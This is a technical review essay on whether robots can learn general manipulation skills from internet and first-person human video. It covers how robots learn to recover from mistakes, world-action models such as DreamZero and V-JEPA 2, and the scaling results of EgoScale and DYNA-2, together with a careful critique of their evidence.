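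After the first round, the data might therefore include a picture of the kettle pushed askew and the movement that would straighten it. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros. The number of rounds needed for its theoretical guarantee grows nearly in proportion to the length of the task, which would be a lot of work for the expert.

A finished video can't replace the expert here, just as it can't in the training method of Ortega and colleagues. Even an expert who is present may struggle to say exactly which motor command they would have given a robot's arm, so roboticists often use a variant in which an operator watches the robot and takes over the controls when it gets into trouble.

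### Recoveries that people do record

Some internet video is unedited, including livestreams that run for hours and most first-person recordings. Edited video also keeps many small corrections, such as a cook shifting her grip on a hot handle or nudging a cup back under the tap, because they last less than a second and nobody notices them. A robot could learn a good deal from these corrections, although they show recovery only when the person was already close to succeeding.

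Compilations of people's accidents are also popular online, and researchers used them to build Oops!, a dataset of unintended actions. Such clips could help a model recognise that something has gone wrong. They are less likely to teach it what to do next, because they usually end soon after the accident, and few viewers would keep watching to see someone clean up.

Researchers have deliberately kept and labelled mistakes in some recordings. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025), a review, found only a handful of datasets from 2018 to 2025 that explicitly support studying such mistakes. An early one, EPIC-Tent, shows people putting up a tent. Its labels mark parts of the task as correct or incorrect but don't distinguish a skipped step from a misplaced pole, though a robot would have to fix the two errors differently. *How to Correctly Make Mistakes* (2026) lists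 several newer first-person collections, including CaptainCook4D, and describes a framework for constructing mistakes within procedures taken from existing recordings.

Experimenters could use the labels in Assembly101 to test directly how editing out failures affects a policy's ability to recover from errors. They could train one policy on all the footage and another on the same footage without the mistakes and corrections, replacing the lost hours with more successful assembly. If both policies recovered from their errors equally well, the missing failures would matter much less than the theory implies.

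Some recoveries get into training data without anyone planning it. The laundry robot that threw a surplus T-shirt back into the bin is one example, and Levine gave Patel another. When a shopping bag tipped over, the robot filling it stood the bag upright again. "We didn't tell anybody to collect data for that," Levine said, though he was sure an operator had picked up a fallen bag at some point. Patel turned a pair of shorts inside out, and the robot turned them back before folding them.

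These recoveries may come as much from teleoperation as from the robots' ability to combine skills, because operators make mistakes and correct them while the computer logs every command. The examples therefore show that large, varied recordings contain useful recoveries by accident, which is encouraging for first-person video. They are weaker evidence about tutorials, whose makers try to remove such mistakes.

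### Practice with corrections

A robot can also collect examples of failure by attempting tasks itself. Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, used this approach to train $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, a vision-language-action model (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, along with images and text from the web. Engineers then adapted it to a task, let it make attempts and trained it again on the results. People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and during some attempts an expert took over to correct mistakes.

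A failed attempt to make espresso may still include a good minute of grinding coffee, so the method evaluates each stretch of action separately. A second network, the value function, estimates how many steps remain until success. If the estimate is 100 and the robot acts for 20 steps, 80 should remain. A new estimate of 60 means the robot has saved 20 steps, and a new estimate of 110 means it has lost 30. This difference is called the advantage. The method labels each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative if it doesn't. The policy trains on both kinds, with the label as part of its input. When engineers use the robot, they set the label to positive, so the policy can learn from bad actions without repeating them.

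The company reports that the attempts and corrections more than doubled the number of successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. In one experiment, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections from an expert, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. Assembling cardboard boxes took more help, with 600 unaided attempts and 360 with interventions in each round. The rate of successes fell after the first round before it doubled.

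Amin and colleagues also explain that corrections alone are not enough, because experts disrupt what the robot was doing when they take over, are inconsistent, and can't easily correct subtle faults such as slowness. They say corrections fix large mistakes, while the robot's own attempts refine the details. But people still had to judge those attempts and reset the scene between them.

The experiments show that a robot that already has the basic skills can learn recovery and reliability through practice. This robot had learned the basic skills from other robots' recorded actions, so the experiments don't show that video can provide them.

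### Practice guided by human video

*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether human video could help robots learn more from practice. A failed attempt shows what the robot did wrong but not what it should have done. The paper's method, Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), works out a better action using models that have learned from people. In effect, it is DAgger with learned models in place of the expert.

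The method needs three networks: a policy that proposes movements, a dynamics model that predicts the scene after each one, and a value model that estimates how close that scene is to success. The researchers pretrained all three on about a million samples from three collections of recordings of people handling objects. They described every movement by the wrist's position and angle and how far the hand had closed, so that the same description fitted a robot's gripper. They then trained the dynamics and value models on about 400 attempts that a robot made in three hours without an operator, partly because human video contains too few of the failures a robot is prone to.

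For each task, the policy also learned from 25 teleoperated demonstrations. The robot then made two rounds of 20 attempts. Suppose that in one attempt it closed its gripper beside a sock instead of around it. DGAC searches the successful attempts for a moment when the robot had made similar progress and the scene looked similar. The sock would have been in a slightly different place, so copying the old movement could miss again. DGAC therefore generates a range of movements guided partly by the successful moment and partly by the current scene. It predicts the result of each and adds the one with the highest value to the training data.

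On five tasks with a mobile robot, the success rate rose from 41.3 per cent before practice to 76.0 per cent after one round and 85.3 per cent after two. On two tasks with a fixed arm, it rose from 36.7 to 70.0 per cent. The average across all seven tasks rose from 40 to 81 per cent.

Chen and colleagues tested the corrections on a robot that they put back into 30 failed situations. The movement that DGAC ranked highest led to success in 19 cases, the middle-ranked movement in ten, and the lowest-ranked in one. This is stronger evidence than the models' own scores, which might have been high even for movements that fail when executed.

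Practice accounts for the rise from 40 to 81 per cent, because the policy that scored 40 per cent had already trained on human video. In a separate comparison, the same procedure without any pretraining on human video reached 52.0 per cent on the mobile robot's five tasks, 33 points below the full system. With half of the human video it reached 60.0 per cent, but each figure rests on 75 trials, too few to distinguish 60 from 52 with confidence. Pretraining on an equal amount of teleoperated robot data gave 61.3 per cent. Human video may have done better because it shows a wider range of household objects, though it also differed from the robot data in viewpoint and actions.

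The dynamics and value models also helped a policy that had learned from robots. π0.5, one of Physical Intelligence's earlier models, succeeded in 62.7 per cent of trials after training on the same 25 demonstrations per task. Practice with DGAC raised this to 88.0 per cent. Practice with the method behind $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ raised it only to 68.0 per cent. This was a poor test of that method, however, because it allowed just 40 attempts per task and no expert corrections, while Amin and colleagues collected hundreds of attempts in each round.

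None of this required web video. The human recordings came with camera positions, and the researchers used measured or estimated depth and wrist movements, which are harder to recover from an edited tutorial. Nobody has yet shown that such tutorials could support the same kind of practice.

### The failures that only a robot can supply

Collecting more data would close part of the gap. Recordings can show what a spill looks like, how people mop it up and which ways of turning an omelette tend to drop it. Companies that already buy first-person footage could get much of this by asking contributors to leave their mistakes in. They might have to change how they pay, because contributors whose clips are rejected for clumsiness will soon learn to film only tidy attempts.

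Other failures depend on the robot and on how much it has learned so far. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to take a drink out of a microwave. It failed at first because its grip was wrong. After the first round of practice corrected the grip, the robot got far enough to fail at putting the drink down, which the second round corrected. The researchers could not have predicted from any dataset made in advance which mistake this policy would make next. A person might never make that mistake, because a hand can close around a slipping can in ways that a gripper cannot.

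Closing this part of the gap took 40 attempts per task, on top of the 25 demonstrations and three hours of unaided practice. That is little enough to be consistent with the middle reading of the video claim. DGAC worked best on small errors. Chen and colleagues examined 37 failed attempts, and the method found usable corrections in all 14 where the robot had stayed close to a successful movement and in ten of the 15 where it had strayed further. In the other eight, the robot had changed the scene so badly that nobody could have completed the task. The method still produced corrections for three of those eight attempts, and they made up about 7 per cent of all the corrections used for training.

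How much a robot can practise therefore depends on how much harm its mistakes could do. Levine compared washing dishes with driving. Parents will let a child wash up unsupervised, although plates may break, but they wouldn't let the same child learn to drive that way. Similarly, a household robot can practise handling socks all night, but it can't learn to carry boiling water past a toddler by trial and error. For tasks like that, other people's accidents and near misses may be the only failures it can safely learn from.

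## Robots pretrained on general web video

A robot can learn from practice only if it already succeeds some of the time. The robots in the practice experiments reached that point by training on other robots' recorded actions or on video that researchers had filmed with known camera positions. Several teams now start instead with a network trained on video that people posted online for others to watch. This is the most direct test of whether pretraining on internet video can produce general agents, as pretraining on text produced language models.

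### From predicted frames to motor commands

Given a picture of a kitchen and the instruction "put the cup in the sink", a video generator can produce a few seconds of video in which a robot arm does this. To use the generator as a policy, engineers need the motor commands that would make the clip come true. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, split the problem in two. If $o$ is what the robot has seen so far, $l$ the instruction, $o'$ the coming frames and $a$ the coming actions, then

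$$p(o', a \mid o, l) = p(o' \mid o, l)\, p(a \mid o, o').$$

The first factor is video prediction, which the generator has already learned from the web. The second is an inverse dynamics model, which usually needs fewer labelled examples than a policy does. The instruction also helps with the problem of mixed goals by limiting the prediction to futures in which someone is trying to move the cup to the sink.

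Engineers can use a separate network for each factor. DreamZero, the world-action model that Ye and colleagues built at NVIDIA, uses one network for both. During training, they take a real clip together with its recorded commands, written $z_1$, and blend it with random noise $z_0$:

$$z_t = t z_1 + (1 - t) z_0.$$

The network receives the blend and learns to predict $z_1 - z_0$, the direction from the noise to the real data. In use, it starts from pure noise ($t = 0$) and follows its predictions for a few steps to produce a clip and matching commands. If a training clip has no recorded commands, the network can still learn from the frames.

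DreamZero produces 48 commands at a time, enough for 1.6 seconds of movement. After the robot carries them out, the system replaces the video frames it predicted with real ones from the camera before predicting again. Errors in the generated video therefore can't build up from one prediction to the next, although the robot's mistakes can still take it into unfamiliar situations.

Another approach skips the learned step from video to commands. In *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate a video of a human hand doing the task, then convert the hand's motion into movements of a robot hand. With a world model that accepts actions as input, a robot can also compare the predicted results of many possible movements and make the one predicted to work best.

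### V-JEPA 2 and planning towards a picture

Meta's V-JEPA 2 compares movements in this way. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes et al., 2025), which LeCun co-authored, follows his proposal to predict abstract representations instead of pixels. The researchers hid parts of videos and trained a network with a billion parameters to predict the representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. The training set contained more than a million hours of internet video and a million images.

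The researchers selected this web video carefully. They kept YouTube scenes that resembled four smaller collections, most of which showed people doing things. They also sampled the instructional clips in HowTo100M more often than a general YouTube collection with twelve times as many hours.

They then froze this network and trained a second one, with 300 million parameters, on just under 62 hours of recordings from DROID, a public collection of teleoperated robot-arm demonstrations. Assran and colleagues call the recordings unlabelled because they did not use information about which task the operator was attempting or whether the attempt worked. But the recordings included the gripper's position and angle in every frame, and the researchers used the changes between frames as actions. The second network learned to predict how the representation of the scene would change after a given action.

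To give the robot a task, someone shows it a picture of the desired result. Let $z$ represent the current view, $z_g$ the picture, and $P(a, z)$ the view that the network predicts after action $a$. The robot looks for the action that minimises

$$\lVert P(a, z) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

the total absolute difference between the predicted view and the goal. It samples 800 movements, concentrates the next 800 around the best of them, and repeats this for ten rounds. It then makes the chosen movement and looks again.

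The researchers tested the system in two labs that do not appear in DROID, without collecting any data there. They compared it with Octo, a policy trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on all of DROID.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
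| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Each figure comes from only 20 trials, ten in each lab. V-JEPA 2 seems to have been better at picking up and placing an object than at grasping one, even though the first task requires grasping, so differences of this size may be due to chance or to details of the set-up. Its lead over Octo is mostly much larger, which suggests that web video can substitute for a great deal of robot data. But Octo copies demonstrators while V-JEPA 2 plans, and planning may account for part of the lead.

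Training on more video did not guarantee a better robot. Assran and colleagues also adapted NVIDIA's Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours, and used it to plan in the same way as V-JEPA 2. In one lab, the robot using Cosmos never managed to grasp the cup or place either object. Because generating pixels is slow, Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, even with a tenth as many samples as V-JEPA 2, which took 16 seconds.

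V-JEPA 2 is still far from a general agent. For picking and placing, a person supplied three pictures in order, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system switched between them after a fixed number of movements. Planning the 18 movements would take almost five minutes, at 16 seconds each. The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. In one test, the movement the system rated best was about half as long as the correct one. An error like that mostly slows the robot down, because the robot looks again after every movement.

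### DreamZero and tasks missing from the robot data

DreamZero started from Wan2.1, a 14-billion-parameter video generator trained on web-scale video. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* describes the Wan models as a common starting point for recent world-action models. Ye and colleagues then trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of teleoperation with the AgiBot G1, a two-armed mobile robot, in 22 places including homes, shops and restaurants. At the earlier rate of 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, collecting this data would take about 2,100 person-hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

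The team compared DreamZero with two vision-language-action models, GR00T N1.6 and π0.5, trained on the same 500 hours of robot data. All the tests used unfamiliar places and objects, and the scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks. On ten tasks that appeared in the robot data, DreamZero scored 62.2 per cent and the better of the other two models scored 27.4. On ten tasks that were not in the data, including ironing and untying shoelaces, the scores were 39.5 and 16.3 per cent. The two comparison models had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots, and versions without that training scored close to zero.

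The second set of tasks comes close to the first requirement for a general agent, that it manage tasks for which nobody deliberately collected data. Nobody had teleoperated the robot through untying a shoelace, but people do untie shoelaces in online video. The rival models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. DreamZero's performance was uneven. It scored 85.7 per cent for taking a hat off a mannequin and 59.2 per cent for shaking hands. These scores also include partial credit, so they can be higher than the share of attempts the robot completes. In a separate test with a single-arm robot trained on DROID, DreamZero averaged 49 per cent progress on unseen tasks but completed only 22.5 per cent of its attempts.

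The comparison doesn't show how much of this ability came from web video. DreamZero's pretraining differed from its rivals', but so did its design, and it kept learning to predict video during robot training. That prediction could help a model learn from 500 hours of varied robot data even without pretraining on web video. Training a version of DreamZero from random parameters on the same robot data would help show how much the web video contributed. The kind of robot data also mattered. In a smaller experiment on easy tasks, training on 500 hours of varied recordings gave a score of 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for 500 hours with many repetitions of 70 tasks.

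Ye and colleagues also tested whether video without action labels could teach DreamZero new tasks. They filmed people doing nine of the unseen tasks, for 12 minutes in total, and trained the model further on this footage mixed with the original robot data. The score on those tasks rose from 38.3 to 54.3 per cent. Twenty minutes of video of another robot raised it to 55.4 per cent.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The scores have standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points, so the 16-point gain is only about 1.2 times its own standard error if the two sets of trials were independent. The improved model also had extra training, which could explain some of the gain. And the researchers filmed exactly the tasks they meant to test instead of using web video.

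Most of DreamZero's failures began with a mistake in the predicted video, which the robot then followed. Ye and colleagues conclude that improving the video generator would directly improve the robot. In their tests, a 5-billion-parameter model scored 21 per cent on easy tasks, compared with 50 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model, partly because the smaller model was more likely to generate things that weren't there. By the same reasoning, the errors that current generators make about friction, mass and force would become errors in the robot's movements. Ye and colleagues also list limits that DreamZero shares with many other policies, including a memory of about six seconds and difficulty with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key.

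Speed was another obstacle, because a simple implementation took 5.7 seconds to compute 1.6 seconds of movement. The team cut this to about 0.15 seconds, or roughly seven predictions a second, with two NVIDIA GB200 chips and a version trained to refine its predictions in one step instead of four. The robot keeps following its previous commands while the network computes the next ones. On a table-clearing task, the one-step version scored 74 per cent, compared with 83 for the four-step version, which takes more than twice as long per prediction. Some vision-language-action models run more than 20 times a second on consumer graphics cards.

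### Company claims about using less robot data

The systems from 1X and from Chen and colleagues come closest to the strong reading, in which video alone yields an agent that acts. 1X, which makes the humanoid robot NEO, says in *From Video to Action* that its policy derives actions from generated video and can handle new objects, motions and tasks without pretraining on large-scale robot data or using related teleoperated demonstrations. This does not rule out the use of a smaller amount of robot data. 1X also designed NEO so that human movements would transfer to it accurately, so the hardware helps close the embodiment gap.

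Chen and colleagues' Large Video Planner converts human hand motion in generated video into robot hand motion for the same purpose. The Kempner Institute's *Large Video Planner* reports that the system consistently outperformed leading vision-language-action models on unfamiliar tasks. Once the conversion exists, a new task may need no robot demonstration, but the converted motion contains no more information about grip force than the generated video did.

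Rhoda AI, a start-up that raised 450 million dollars when it emerged from secrecy in March 2026, makes a claim closer to the middle reading. Evertiq's *Rhoda raises 450 million to advance robotic intelligence* (2026) reports that the company pretrains its model on hundreds of millions of online videos, then uses a smaller amount of robot data to teach it how predicted video corresponds to a robot's actions. Rhoda AI's *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners* (2026) calls the result a Direct Video-Action Model. The RoboPapers podcast episode *Ep#79* puts the pretraining data at hundreds of years of video, and the robot data for a new task at as little as 20 hours.

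Twenty hours is far more than the handful of demonstrations that a general agent should need, though it is little compared with hundreds of years of video. At the teleoperation rate used above, collecting that much would take about 86 person-hours for every new task. That may be worthwhile for a factory that will repeat the task for years, but far too much for a household robot that has to open an unfamiliar kettle.

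The video-generation company Runway introduced its world-action model Praxis-1 on 30 September 2026 and published an account of its training in November. It released the model's parameters publicly, so others can test it. Runway says that Praxis-1 learns from large-scale video how objects behave and how tasks unfold before it is fine-tuned for a particular robot.

O'Shei (2026) reports in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics* that Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2 per cent of 1,200 episodes on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, ahead of open alternatives such as Cosmos 3 Nano. Runway also says that, after 30 minutes of examples, a humanoid made by its partner Noble Machines cleared a disorderly pile of planks in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate reliability precisely, since six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to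 88 per cent.

The RoboLab score is statistically more reliable, because over 1,200 episodes chance alone would move it by only about 3 percentage points in either direction. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* explains that the company built RoboLab because many benchmarks run too few trials and test a policy in the same kind of scenes it trained on. However, RoboLab is a simulation, and Praxis-1 failed more than half the episodes.

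Its rank also depends on which tasks the benchmark includes. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes how OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra briefly led another benchmark, RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robot models. Astra struggled with precise movements but did very well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. If the benchmark had included a few more tasks that required precise movements, a different model might have led.

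### Separating web video from robot data

A fully trained robot's score reflects the combined effect of everything its network learned from. Researchers can isolate the effect of each source by changing it and keeping the rest the same, which is called an ablation. Several 2026 studies did this with world-action models, though mostly in simulation.

*OpenWAM* (2026) compared three starting points, keeping the later training otherwise the same: random parameters, the web-trained video generator Wan2.2, and a model pretrained on video of robots. Starting from Wan2.2 worked substantially better than starting from random parameters. Starting from the robot-video model worked better still, raising success from about 68 per cent with Wan2.2 to 97.8 per cent in one design, and from about 62 to 96.6 per cent in another.

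*Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also found an advantage in starting from a pretrained video generator. After training on the same robot footage, a 14-billion-parameter model that started as a Wan model predicted unseen robot video much better than one that started with random parameters. This comparison did not measure whether robots completed tasks.

Robot video may help largely by familiarising a model with how a robot and its surroundings look on camera. *X-World* (2026) separately varied two stages of training, adapting a video model to robot footage and pretraining it on actions, before the same final training on the LIBERO benchmark. With neither stage, the model succeeded in 92.1 per cent of trials. Adapting it to robot video raised this to 97.4, and adding action pretraining raised it to 98.5. Action pretraining without the video stage lowered overall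 success to 89.5 per cent, and success on the longest tasks from 81.2 to 72.4. The experiment doesn't show why. One possibility is that the network lost some of what it had learned from video because it had to learn what robots look like and how to control them at the same time.

*Surgical WAM* (2026) gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. Pretraining on video without actions raised a surgical robot policy's best success rate from 79 to 86 per cent, and the policy reached its best rate in half as many training steps. But its performance fell as fine-tuning continued. The paper attributes this to overfitting on a small set of demonstrations, which made the network gradually lose what it had learned from video.

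Recorded actions help too, at least when a model trains on enough kinds of them. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs* describes two policies based on Cosmos 3 that trained on DROID with the same method and computing power. The policy that started from the base model succeeded in 28.1 per cent of RoboLab trials. The other, whose starting model had also trained on actions from many domains, succeeded in 36.8 per cent. The stated difference between the starting models was the action data, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of that data than for the model's architecture, which NVIDIA uses it to support.

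*XPACE* (2026) comes closest to the experiment that the middle reading requires, which holds the action data fixed while increasing the amount of video. It further trained an existing video generator on different amounts of video without action labels, then gave each version identical training on actions. Using an eighth of the video reduced the error in predicting actions by 8.1 per cent, and using all of it reduced the error by 12.5 per cent. After the first eighth, each doubling therefore added about 1.5 percentage points on average, so the gain continued but required increasingly more video. The test measured error on recorded demonstrations, not closed-loop success.

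These results firmly support the weak reading, because a network that starts from general video learns to control a robot better than one that starts from scratch. The middle reading has partial support. DreamZero made some progress on tasks that its operators had never demonstrated, which is the kind of generality video would have to provide, but nobody has shown how much of that progress depends on web video. In OpenWAM, a model pretrained on robot video added about 30 points, so it is harder to argue that web video supplied most of the ability there. Web video seems to lack, among other things, footage from a robot's point of view, with an arm or a pair of hands at work in the foreground, and people can film something close to that without a robot.

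## Robots pretrained on first-person human video

Many groups now train on egocentric video because it is closer to a robot's point of view, usually starting with a generator already trained on web video. *ZimaBlue* (2026), a study by the Chinese retailer JD's Joy Future Academy, gives further reasons. Web video contains animation, special effects and cuts. Generators trained on it learn to make clips that look right for a description, but a robot needs to predict what will follow from its instruction. Many generators also process a whole clip at once, while a robot can only use what has already happened.

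Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, agree that ordinary video generation doesn't teach a model how actions change the world. But their model, LingBot-VA 2.0, still learns latent actions from web video, and it also uses egocentric video.

### Turning a filmed hand into a gripper

In first-person video, the hands are large and mostly in view, so software can track them and turn their movements into action labels. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes each hand with eight numbers. Three give the wrist's position, four give its orientation, and one gives how far open a gripper should be in place of the hand. The last is the distance between the tips of the thumb and index finger, scaled from 0 for a closed hand to 1 for an open one. If the fingertips touch when the hand is closed and are 12 centimetres apart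 when it is open, a gap of 6 centimetres gives 0.5. A policy can then learn to output these numbers by behavioural cloning, as it would with commands an operator had sent to a robot. The labels don't record how hard the fingers press.

Most of this footage had to be specially recorded, whereas the text used to train language models already existed. *HumanScale* lists Egocentric-100K, a dataset for which 14,228 factory workers wore cameras mounted on glasses. For *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues told the people they filmed to repeat each task and keep their hands in view. A million hours of demonstrations would take about 1.3 million person-hours, or some 670 years of full-time work for one person, at the rate given earlier for people filming their own hands (45 minutes of demonstration per person-hour).

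HumanNet, the main source for both *HumanScale* and *Open-HumanWAM*, is a partial exception, because its first-person video comes from the internet. Ma and colleagues started with about 90,000 hours and kept 40,744 after removing footage with hidden hands, unsteady tracking or long pauses. The remaining episodes average less than five seconds, compared with 73 seconds in the largest of their purpose-made collections. The internet therefore contains a lot of first-person video, but software had to estimate the hand movements, a language model had to write the captions, and little of the video shows a long task from beginning to end.

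### EgoScale and its scaling law

EgoScale, published by NVIDIA in February 2026, trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video covering 6,015 tasks in homes, flower shops, repair shops and thousands of other places. An Apple Vision Pro headset tracked the hands accurately in 829 of those hours. For the rest, software estimated the hands' positions from the video. The researchers converted the finger positions into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 independent movements.

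To measure the effect of more data, the researchers trained copies of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video. They then trained each copy on robot demonstrations of five tasks: rolling up a shirt, sorting cards, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and transferring liquid with a syringe. Each task had 100 demonstrations, except the shirt task, which had 20. The average completion score, which gives partial credit, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

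The researchers also measured how well each copy predicted hand movements in human videos it had not seen. The error $L$ followed

$$L = 0.024 - 0.003 \ln D,$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.998, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The paper defines $D$ as hours of video, but the formula would then give a negative error beyond about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for an average of squared differences. It makes sense if $D$ is in thousands of hours, in which case the error fell from about 0.024 to 0.015.

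NVIDIA reports that this error closely tracks success on the robot, which would let a company judge new data without running a robot. The evidence is thin, because the comparison uses five models that differ only in how much video they were trained on. Anything that improved steadily with more video would track robot success across those five. A harder test would compare models trained on equal amounts of data but with different errors.

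The labels seem to have mattered a lot. When the researchers trained on wrist movements without finger movements, the robot did poorly on every task, often holding tools too loosely or closing its hand too soon. EgoScale is therefore evidence for pretraining on labelled human video, unlike DreamDojo, for which Gao and colleagues used latent actions instead of labels on 44,000 hours of video.

A further experiment added a middle stage of training, with about 50 hours of human data and 4 hours of robot data from 344 tabletop tasks, recorded with matching cameras. The model then folded a shirt with a score of 0.88 after a single robot demonstration, and unscrewed water bottles with a score of 0.55 after one demonstration per bottle. Models that skipped either the large human dataset or the middle stage failed. These results come close to the requirement that a general agent adapt from few examples,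 although for the shirt the model also had 100 human demonstrations, filmed to match the robot's view, and the middle stage had included folding towels.

### What a log-linear law does and doesn't promise

Under a law of the form $L = a - b \ln D$, each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, $b \ln 2$, which is about 0.002 with EgoScale's figures. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours lowers the error by as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but requires ten times as much extra video. A company can use such a law to estimate what the next batch of data will achieve, but each equal improvement requires twice as much additional data as the last.

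The law also can't hold indefinitely. EgoScale's formula reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, but its published coefficients are rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere from under 1 million to 18 million. At JD's planned 10 million hours, the formula may therefore predict negative error, which is impossible. NVIDIA does not extrapolate beyond the range it measured.

The usual law for language models avoids this problem by including a floor:

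$$L = E + \frac{A}{D^{\alpha}},$$

where $E$ is the part of the error that no amount of data removes. EgoScale's range is too short to tell the two shapes apart. If the error followed the language-model formula with $E = 0$ and the same values at 1,000 and 20,000 hours, a straight line against the logarithm of the data would still fit it with an $R^2$ of about 0.995. Whether the error is heading for a floor, and how high that floor is, matters more to a company buying millions of hours than how neatly the first 20,000 fit.

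The variety of the video also matters, not only the number of hours. Ma and colleagues found that success rose faster when they added new tasks and scenes along with more hours than when they added only hours. A million hours from a few thousand similar factories might lead to much less success than the trend from more varied footage predicts.

### DYNA-2 and the lockbox key

Dyna Robotics (2026), a Californian company with robots working in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, extended the range fifty-fold in August 2026. It trained versions of DYNA-2, a world-action model, on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of egocentric human video. A million hours is about 170 years of waking life. Pretraining included no robot data for any version.

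The newsletter article *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports results from the company's technical report. After post-training on robot data, the four versions scored 20, 28, 45 and 53 per cent across 14 tasks. The version pretrained on a million hours of video turned the key of a lockbox in 90 per cent of attempts, while the versions pretrained on 100,000 hours or fewer never did.

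If the lockbox task is one of the 14 tasks in the average and they all count equally, it alone added 6.4 of the 8 points gained between 100,000 and a million hours of data. The other 13 tasks would have improved by an average of only 1.7 points. The average would then rise smoothly even though most tasks had nearly stopped improving.

A jump like this also shows that a law about averages is little help in predicting a particular skill. Someone who had seen the first three results would have had no reason to expect the robot to turn the key at a million hours. More video may make other tasks possible too, but we can't tell from the curve which ones, or how much video they would need.

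Dyna's press release describes training DYNA-2 on "pure video instead of scarce action data". According to the newsletter, however, the company tracked hands in three dimensions and derived action labels from the wrists and grasps, so the pretraining data included actions but no robot commands. The release also highlights a rise in the success rate from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent, but according to the newsletter this result comes from a single manufacturing task.

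Dyna designed, ran and scored the tests itself, and it has released no weights, code or data. Before any robot training, the company tested the model on 39 tasks, 27 of which come from a public dataset, so outsiders could repeat part of the work. Ma and colleagues describe this test as predicting a robot's actions, which is easier than carrying them out.

The four averages suggest a gain of about 11 percentage points for each tenfold increase in video. At that rate, reaching 90 per cent would take roughly 2 billion hours, about seven times Goldberg's estimate for all of YouTube. This extrapolation is crude because the rate changed from step to step and a success rate has to level off before 100 per cent. Still, the result is consistent with the Micro1 executive's view that the field needed "probably billions of hours".

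### Whether human video can replace robot data

*HumanScale* compared a model pretrained on 5,000 hours of human video from HumanNet with one pretrained on 5,000 hours of teleoperated data from many kinds of robot. Both started from the web-trained generator Wan2.2 and were later trained on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. On 25 other tasks, the error in predicting the robot's actions fell steadily from 0.0234 to 0.0204 as the human video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours. With robot data, improvement stalled.

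According to the paper's summary, the model pretrained on human video had a 24 per cent lower prediction error than one pretrained on the same amount of robot data, and its success rate on a real robot was 52.5 per cent higher in familiar conditions and 90 per cent higher in unfamiliar ones. But the results section gives the same 24 per cent as the improvement over a model with neither kind of pretraining, so the size of the advantage over robot data is unclear.

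The two datasets also differed in variety. The researchers selected human video that covered many objects, skills and places, whereas much of the robot data repeated scripted tasks in a few settings. The experiment is good evidence that varied human video can beat repetitive robot data, but it doesn't show how well equally varied robot data would work. On RoboCasa365, a simulated kitchen benchmark, ZimaBlue came second to Xiaomi-Robotics-1, which used more than 100,000 hours of recorded actions. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, people made most of those recordings with hand-held devices. Kareer and colleagues describe one such device, a gripper that tracks its own movement. Recorded actions may still be more useful than human video when someone can collect them at the same scale.

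Kareer and colleagues, most of whom work at Physical Intelligence, tested human video at a later stage, when fine-tuning π0.5. They used an even mix of robot data for a familiar task and human video that introduced something new. For example, the robot data showed eggs going into cartons, and the human video showed someone sorting the eggs by colour. Adding 14 hours of human video across four tasks raised success at tidying a spice rack in an unfamiliar home from 32 to 71 per cent, and at tidying a dresser from 25 to 50. The score for clearing a table with new objects rose from 53 to 63, and accuracy at sorting eggs from 57 to 78.

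The researchers then repeated the experiment with models that had seen less varied robot data during pretraining. Models with no robot pretraining, or with a quarter of the full variety of tasks and scenes, gained nothing from the human video. Models with three-quarters or more of the variety gained substantially, and the gains were largest when pretraining also included other kinds of robot. Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) reports that egg sorting kept improving with human video, but stopped improving at about 60 per cent of the robot data without it.

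The researchers found a possible reason in how the models represented human hands and robot arms. The two representations were quite different in models with little or no robot pretraining, but overlapped in models with varied robot pretraining. All the models compared had been fine-tuned on the same human video, so the difference came from the robot data. This fits co-author Sergey Levine's suggestion that a model learns more from video once it can control a robot.

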